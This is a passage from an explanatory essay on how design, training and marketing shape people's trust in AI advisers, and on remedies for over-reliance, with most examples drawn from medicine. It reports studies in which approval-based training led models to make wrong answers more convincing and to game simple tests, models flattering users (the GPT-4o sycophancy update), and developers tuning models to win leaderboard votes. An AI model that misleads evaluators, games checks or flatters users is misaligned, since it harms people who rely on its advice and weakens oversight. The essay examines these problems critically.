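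The department maintained that the review's findings and recommendations still stood. That may be true, since a conclusion can be sound even if a citation supporting it is false. But the citations were part of the reason to believe the findings, and readers could not easily tell which other parts of the work had been checked as little.

The original version hadn't mentioned AI, so the officials who accepted it were relying on Deloitte's name. The name was some evidence of quality because the firm's staff had traditionally done and checked the work, much as Memorial Sloan Kettering's reputation came from treating real patients. It became weaker evidence once a language model did part of the work, and the officials couldn't have known this from the report's appearance. They may also have had a reason not to look closely, because a review from a well-known firm protects a department from criticism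 even if nobody checks its references. The public record doesn't show whether trust in the firm or the wish for protection mattered more.

The review covered a computer system that automatically penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. One of the errors Rudge found was an invented quotation from the court case that ended Robodebt.

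## How design and marketing manipulate the signals

Officials who buy a report or a computer system depend on a seller who gains from their trust whether or not the product deserves it, and AI developers gain in the same way. This gives developers a reason to add signals of quality, such as polish, to bad systems. Once that is easy to do, those signals no longer help buyers tell good systems from bad ones.

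Sometimes a company manipulates advice on purpose. In January 2020 the American health-records company Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer in return for putting alerts in the software doctors used with patients. It agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. Drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind some alerts and the criteria for showing them, and Practice Fusion had sold the pain alert by promising that doctors would prescribe more opioids. An alert in a clinic's own records system looks like medical guidance whoever paid for it. These alerts followed simple rules and weren't AI, but a doctor would have the same difficulty recognising a sponsor's influence on an AI adviser.

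Developers keep other misleading features through selection, without intending to mislead anyone. For example, a developer might test two versions of an adviser on 1,000 questions each and keep the one whose answers users approve more often.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 780 |
| Right answers that users approve | 720 (90%) | 702 (90%) |
| Wrong answers that users approve | 80 (40%) | 154 (70%) |
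| All approved answers | 800 | 856 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 10% | 18% |

Version B gets higher approval although it is less accurate, and its whole lead comes from wrong answers that users didn't notice. A developer who sees only the approval figures may sincerely believe that B is better. Measuring accuracy separately would address this problem, but laws against lying would not. The choice is no longer innocent once the developer learns that users prefer the less accurate version and keeps it anyway.

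### Training on human approval

A common way of training language models makes this selection automatic. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes answers better or only more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The ratings for the first model's answers came either from people who had judged similar answers or from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on AI answers. The researchers rewarded the second model for any program that passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that people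 check programs with a few simple tests. New evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, public votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
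| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. After the first kind of training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than guessing.

Before the training, the passage model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. This made wrong answers harder to reject, because a contradiction is one of the few warnings a layperson can notice. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

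These models were small and are now out of date, and nobody can carefully read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) in three minutes. A doctor with more time might do better, but many doctors don't have it. The fault lay mainly in the feedback, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

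Approval can also reward *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. A doctor might ask, "Since this lump is harmless, how long can we wait before the next scan?" A model can accept the premise or question it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training can turn a small bias in people's ratings into a larger one in the model. In the simplest case, with one agreeing reply and one correcting reply, a standard formula for the result of training is

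odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(k × d)

Here d is how much higher the agreeing reply scores, and k is how strongly training optimizes for the score. If a model initially accepts false premises 30% of the time and agreeing raises the score slightly (d = 0.5), the same rater bias increases that share to 41% when k = 1 and to 76% when k = 4.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

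OpenAI's tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users. But its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the decision to overrule the testers is harder to excuse than the original bias.

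Experts told Fortune (2025) that this problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix. But developers can reduce it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 flattered people much less often than GPT-4.5 did. An AI medical adviser with a thumbs-up button would still have the original weakness, because doctors would usually click the button before anyone knew whether the diagnosis was right.

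### Rankings based on votes

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, also ranks models for buyers. A visitor enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then turns millions of votes into a score for each model. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A's answer beats B's depends on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

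chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted, so a high score can reflect style. In August 2024 the site's organisers began to separate the two by adding a term for style:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + g × s))

Here s measures how much longer A's answer is, relative to the combined length of both, and g is the effect of length on votes. A computer finds the strengths and g that best fit all the votes. It can separate the effect of strength from that of length because the same model writes the longer answer in some comparisons and the shorter one in others. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, g is large, and a model that always writes at length gets less credit for its wins.

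LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this method to length and to the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If two models were equally strong, one extra unit of normalised length would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Correcting for style lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

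The correction can treat some real quality as style, because a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised experiments. The correction also covers only the features someone thought to include. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emojis and positive tone. In 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site found two more biases in one type of vote. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

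Even a ranking perfectly corrected for style would still measure what voters like, and voters often can't tell whether an answer is true. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Replacing the voters with AI may not help. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that a model trained to predict human ratings can develop a strong preference for a particular format when less than 1% of its training data is biased.

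A second dispute concerns what developers do before a model appears in the ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which developers can use to train models to do well in this kind of vote. In their experiment, training on such data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

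LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The organisers said any developer could test several versions and that their policy had been public since March 2024. They pointed out that the related test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. They calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions would add only about 11 points to a score, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and the organisers depend on the ranking's reputation.

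The organisers' calculation answers only part of the criticism. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score is partly luck, like that of the best of five systems in a hospital's test, and new votes will correct it. But if the versions are equally accurate and voters like some of them more, the developer will publish the most likeable one, and new votes will confirm its high score. The programmer Simon Willison similarly complained that the organisers' reply left out the incentive to pick the best of many private versions.

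Meta's entry is the clearest example. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). They then added the version that Meta had released to the public. Since September 2025 Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In 2026 it also introduced rankings based on behaviour in real tasks, such as how often users have to correct a model. These should be harder to win with formatting alone, though users won't correct errors they don't notice.

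### Defaults, personas and one-click acceptance

Design can increase reliance without changing what anyone believes about a system. Two American emergency departments set their software to suggest 10 tablets for opioid prescriptions. Doctors could type any other number, but Delgado and colleagues (2018) found that the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from about 21% to 43%. The study compared prescriptions before and after the change, so other causes may have contributed. The hospitals wanted to limit opioid use, but a drug company could have used the same technique to increase it.

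An AI adviser that fills in a treatment plan for the doctor to approve sets a default too. Suppose a doctor gets 60 recommendations a day and has doubts about six. If accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a two-minute form, acting on every doubt takes 12 minutes a day. A tired doctor may accept some of the six without trusting them, and the developer can then advertise the high acceptance rate as proof of trust. The call workers in Allegheny County faced a similar imbalance when they disagreed with a high score.

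The evidence on human-like personas is less consistent. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a name and a typing animation led people to overuse the AI, but experiments on whether a friendly manner changes decisions had conflicting results. A persona costs a developer almost nothing, so it may be worth adding even if it works only sometimes.

### Accuracy claims and enforcement

Marketing can also make direct evidence misleading. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, has acted against several AI companies for claims they couldn't support.

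Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, and that its underlying model was built to classify only academic writing. Suppose a teacher uses the tool on a set of essays, one in ten of which is AI-written, and it is equally accurate on AI-written and human-written essays. At 98% accuracy, 84% of the essays it flags are AI-written. At 53%, only 11% are, so a flag is almost worthless as evidence against a student. The FTC's order, which became final that August, imposed no fine but required Workado to notify customers and to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claims.

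DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had employed no lawyers to check it. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, tell past subscribers about the limits of the service and stop making such claims without evidence.

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI that summarised patients' records, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. By the rule of thumb for rare errors, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support that figure. In a 2024 case, the Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures or have an independent auditor assess them.

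Regulators bring such cases after customers have bought the product, and they can't test every claim. They also do little about claims that are true but misleading, such as Epic's figures for its first sepsis model.

### How strong AI persuasion is

A chatbot can also argue for its own advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human without knowing which, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had researched the topics and could win cash prizes, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than that. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people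 to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

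Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied (r = 0.05). The researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so the exact cause is uncertain. But the finding fits the experiments in which longer explanations raised people's confidence without being more accurate.

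Other research suggests that AI's power to persuade is limited. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. However, Argyle et al. (2025) found little benefit from tailoring messages to each person. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their views but never more confident. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

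The biggest limit on AI persuasion may be how rarely persuasive conversations happen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. After eight weeks, support had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect. By comparison, one openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

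The covert chatbot mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. Brief mentions also seemed to have little effect, since people who saw more of them weren't more persuaded. Users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade.

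The participants in all these experiments were members of the public discussing political questions or a small donation, rather than professionals using advice at work, so their changes of mind don't show how often a radiologist would accept a wrong diagnosis. A radiologist can compare the AI's claims with the scan, and a laboratory test may later show who was right.

A professional may be more exposed in two respects, though. First, a doctor opens an AI adviser to discuss the patient's treatment, whereas the covert chatbot could argue its case only when its subject came up. In an earlier part of the experiment that was closer to the doctor's situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Attitudes moved about five times as far as they did after the eight weeks of covert argument. Second, the fading of opinions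 offers a patient little protection, because the doctor may write the prescription the same day.

### Informing or manipulating

Raising trust can help users. The dermatology physicians, for example, would probably have accepted more of CORA's useful corrections if they had known how often it was right. A hospital with a well-tested system has good reason to tell its doctors the test results.

A design feature can improve decisions and still be manipulative. Suppose a friendly persona makes a doctor accept 10 percentage points more of an AI's corrections, whether they are right or wrong. Without the AI, the doctor is right in 750 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's. If the AI is 95% accurate, the persona leads to 20 more right decisions, but if the AI is 70% accurate, it leads to 5 fewer. The developer of the worse system can add the persona just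 as easily, so the doctor can't use it to tell which system is better.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits the opioid alerts but not a persona that everyone can see. Cass Sunstein's definition covers influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect. That includes the persona, but it may also include a regulator's certificate that a busy doctor accepts without much thought.

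The causal condition that Jacovi and colleagues set for warranted trust suggests a more useful test. A message or feature fails if it would raise trust just as much if the system were worse. The error rate from an independent test on local patients passes, because a worse system would have had a higher error rate. A persona or a confident tone fails. A true but selective statistic also fails, since a developer can often find some group of patients on which even a poor system scores 95%.

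Defaults are harder to judge because they influence people just as much when the advice is bad. Suppose a hospital makes the AI's treatment plan the default because a trial found that the plans contained fewer errors than its doctors' own. The hospital wouldn't have done this if the plans were bad, so the doctors' reliance on them still depends on their reliability, provided that the hospital keeps measuring errors and would remove the default if they increased. The hospital should also tell the doctors why it chose the default, so that they can object if their patients differ from those in the trial. A supplier that sets the same default because it earns a fee for every accepted plan has no such justification, even if the plans happen to be good.

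## Ways to correct misplaced trust

When doctors follow too much bad AI advice, their hospital can give them better information about the AI, make them think harder about its recommendations, change the order in which they work, or take on new duties itself. Any of these might help doctors tell good advice from bad, or might only make them trust all of the AI's advice less.

Suppose a doctor is right in 750 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an AI is right in 900, with independent errors. Only the AI is right in 225 cases, and only the doctor in 75. If a remedy makes the doctor 20 percentage points more likely to reject the AI's advice whenever they disagree, the doctor keeps 15 more right answers but misses 45 more useful corrections. If the remedy has this effect only when the AI is wrong, the doctor keeps the 15 right answers without missing any corrections. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites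 a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance, so lowering trust in all AI advice could often worsen the more common problem.

### A traffic light for AI advice

In the first trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, errors planted in AI advice misled physicians with AI training. The team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians each worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

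The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was also the model that gave the advice. Under the registered plan, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

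Graders scored the physicians' answers in much the same way as in the first trial. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Seeing the ratings probably helped in this test, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large.

The overall score doesn't show whether the physicians became better at telling good advice from bad. Their average gain would be 7.6 points if they gained 15.2 points on the three flawed cases and didn't change on the others, but also if they gained 20 points on the flawed cases and lost 4.8 on the others. If the second pattern is what happened, the same remedy would lower average scores by about 2.3 points in a hospital where the AI is wrong only 10% of the time.

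The trial also tested two remedies at once. The accuracy figure may have produced the whole effect by reminding physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes, or the light may have produced it by showing them where to look. Separating the two would take four groups: one with both, one with neither and one with each alone. In an earlier experiment, even random expressions of doubt improved people's answers, so a fifth group could see random colours to test whether the light's information mattered.

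### When the rating models share the AI's mistakes

The light is itself an indirect signal, and it helps only if the rating models tend to rate wrong advice as doubtful. The trial tested them on errors that the researchers had inserted, whereas in a hospital the mistakes would be the AI's own. The rating models might make the same mistakes, and GPT-5.1 would be rating its own.

An invented example with 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, shows how much this matters.

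| Rating models | Red lights on the 100 wrong recommendations | Red lights on the 900 right ones | Chance of error with a red light | Chance of error without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share few of the AI's errors | 70 | 90 | 44% | 4% |
| Share most of the AI's errors | 20 | 90 | 18% | 9% |

When the models share most of the AI's errors, a recommendation without a red light is almost as likely to be wrong as a randomly chosen one. A doctor who is less careful when there is no red light would then do worse than one who never saw the lights.

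*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In the forecasting comparison in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.78, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The correlation was just as high after the researchers removed questions whose answers might have been in the training data.

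Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions and found that the more consistently a model gave the same answer, the more likely it was to be right. But the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, and consistency was least useful as a guide to correctness for the most consistent of the leading models. Confident errors also recurred across different companies' models.

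Models' reported confidence can be uninformative because it hardly varies. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored texts for qualities such as political risk and stated their confidence in each score. About 30% of the confidence ratings were exactly 0.80, and more than four fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. A model's confidence barely predicted how far its score was from the seven models' consensus. The consensus may be wrong, so this isn't a direct test of accuracy, but a traffic light that signals confidence needs ratings that differ between cases.

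People respond to an AI's confidence ratings whether or not the ratings are informative. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It rose by only 2 points on puzzles where the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. All participants saw the same ratings on the same puzzles, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the gap.

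A signal that is new to people may have no effect until someone explains it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an AI assessed prices separately from images and from listed attributes, and a conflict between the two assessments could mean that its advice was wrong. Showing people the conflict didn't change their decisions. The interface didn't include an explanation of what a conflict meant, which may be why, though the particular conflicts they saw may also have seemed unimportant.

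### Warnings and training

A general warning is the easiest remedy to add, because a developer can attach the same sentence to every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared this with two more elaborate designs. About 400 American adults answered two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and answered again. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, or as an argument that never stated its answer.

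| Version of the advice | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 63% |

The last column includes cases where the person's own answer was also wrong, so it isn't quite the same as relative self-reliance (RSR). Highlighting and the unstated answer seem to have lowered trust in general, though their effect on the use of good advice could be due to chance. Only the reminder seemed to help people tell good advice from bad. It may have prompted some people to check the advice, as the random expressions of doubt may have done.

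This is weak evidence for reminders, because each person answered only two logic questions and the result was barely statistically significant. When the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar, none of the three designs improved their overall use of the advice. The paper also warns that people may learn to ignore a sentence that appears under every answer.

Training takes longer but can be more specific. One method is to find the kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong and describe them to people before they use it. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that this helped people predict the model's failures in 10 subjects but made their predictions worse in 4, possibly because some descriptions were harder to apply. The training would also go out of date when the developer updated the model.

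General courses on AI have even less evidence behind them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a lecture and a practical exercise for medical students, notes that few researchers have evaluated such training. Asking participants whether they trust AI less isn't an adequate test because, according to the review *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a fall in reported trust doesn't consistently change how much people rely on AI.

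### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts the habit of accepting an answer without thinking about it. Clinicians used it before AI, for example in checklists and diagnostic time-outs. The best-known test with AI advice, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

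Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, these three designs reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%, and raised the share who chose the right one from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

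Across all the questions, people identified the right ingredient 56% of the time with immediate advice and 57% with forcing. These averages imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, whereas it raised their accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong. If the same effects held for other AI systems, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points.

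People also found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its interface by asking doctors which one they preferred could therefore choose the least safe one. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy hard thinking. Their figures support this when people had to give the complete answer, but when they only had to find the ingredient, forcing helped those who enjoy hard thinking and those who don't by similar amounts.

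Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer and have people solve parts of the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared this with showing people the AI's two most likely answers, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing the two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. Splitting the problem into parts avoided this imbalance, which the paper interprets as a lower risk of over-reliance. But accuracy was 25.1 points lower than with the two answers when the AI was right,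 and no higher when it was wrong, so the method may reduce over-reliance only because people get little help from the AI.

Rewards can also make people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could ask an AI almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer. When participants were paid for accuracy, they asked the AI less, overrode it more and got more answers right. But the AI's advice was usually wrong, so any drop in reliance would have helped. Paying doctors for accuracy might have a different effect if the AI's advice were good.

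Having physicians answer before they saw the AI's advice didn't clearly help in Everett and colleagues' trial of a customised GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report of that trial, found that physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. The AI was usually good and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial mostly tested whether physicians accepted good advice. Answering first might still protect them from bad advice. It also lets the hospital measure how much physicians rely on the AI, by giving it their first answers for comparison. The hospital should keep those answers from the AI, though, because the AI tended to repeat them.

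### Second opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested second opinions in three experiments in which participants had an AI's advice when judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, some participants always saw a second opinion as well. They followed the AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its right advice, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the many second opinions that disagreed with the AI when it was right. The effect was similar whether the second opinion supposedly came from another person or another AI.

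In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once over-relied on the AI less without under-relying on it more, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. The researchers compared them with similar participants who had no such option, but that can't remove every difference between the groups.

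Asking more AI systems doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer is more likely to make different mistakes, but costs more. A hospital can limit the cost by asking for a second opinion only when the doctor and the AI disagree. In the example at the start of this section, they disagree in 300 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 225 of those. Suppose the colleague is right 75% of the time and makes independent errors.

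| Colleague sides with | Cases | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | about 188 | 90% | 10% |
| The doctor | about 112 | 50% | 50% |

Deciding by majority would give 225 right answers on average, the same as always following the AI. But the colleague's opinion shows where a further test such as a biopsy would be most useful, because the result is much more likely to change the decision in the 112 evenly balanced cases than in the other 188.

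### Drills with planted errors

Many companies send their staff fake scam emails to see who clicks on the links. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for people who use AI advice. In a *reliance drill*, an organisation secretly plants errors in an AI's recommendations and records whether people notice.

To prepare a drill, the investigators first choose errors that the staff would have avoided without the AI, because missing an error that a doctor would have made anyway isn't evidence of over-reliance. They then assess the risks, and edit the AI's recommendations by hand or instruct the model to give a convincing wrong answer. Someone must be ready to stop the drill before a wrong answer reaches a patient. Afterwards, the investigators check for harm, explain the drill to the staff, and respond to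 missed errors with anything from a warning to a redesign of the work.

Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors among 200 AI recommendations, and a doctor catches 12 and misses 8, or 40%. The true share missed could plausibly be between 22% and 61%, based on the Wilson formula for small samples. If the AI made 200 similar errors a year, the best estimate is that the doctor would miss 80, but the number could be as low as 44 or as high as 123. If the hospital planted 200 errors and the doctor caught 120, the range for the share missed would narrow to between 33% and 47%.

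Small drills also measure improvement poorly. A doctor who catches 15 of 20 new errors after taking a course may not have improved, because a doctor whose true rate was still 60% would catch 15 or more about 13% of the time. Pooling results from many doctors shows more reliably whether the course works, but not whether a particular doctor needs it.

The hospital must also count how often the doctor rejects sound advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this point about tests of AI use in general. If the hospital counted only the errors caught, a doctor who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. Suppose the doctor who caught 12 of the 20 errors also rejected 36 of the 180 sound recommendations. If the doctor kept rejecting advice at the same rates in ordinary cases, and the AI were wrong in 5% of them, only about 14% of the rejections would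 be correct.

Hunter and colleagues describe a procedure but don't report a trial of it, so their paper doesn't show that drills improve decisions. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own, and doctors who know about the drills may be more alert than usual. Staff may also become anxious, reject too much good advice afterwards or switch to AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. For some work, such as the control of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

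### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in credit, welfare, policing and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced" (quoted in Hunter and colleagues). For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions.

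Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An official who understands a fraud score well but isn't allowed to override it wouldn't qualify.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The first date is for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the second is for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. In the original Act, these products included medical devices.

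Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A developer could try to satisfy the part about automation bias with a warning or a training module, but in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues, even physicians trained in using AI scored lower when its advice was wrong. Drills or records of overrides would be better evidence that oversight works.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must use medical information such as patient records to support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. An AI that reads scans of lumps can't qualify, but one that suggests diagnoses from a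 doctor's notes might.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on, how well it did in testing and what its limits are. The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions, because a doctor may have no time to review the reasons. In the revision, the agency also relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, saying it didn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

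The American exemption depends on whether a doctor can review the reasons for the advice, but doctors may not review them, or may review them badly. The dermatology physicians who used CORA could see its passages and still abandoned some of their correct answers when its advice was wrong.

### Whether a person is a safeguard

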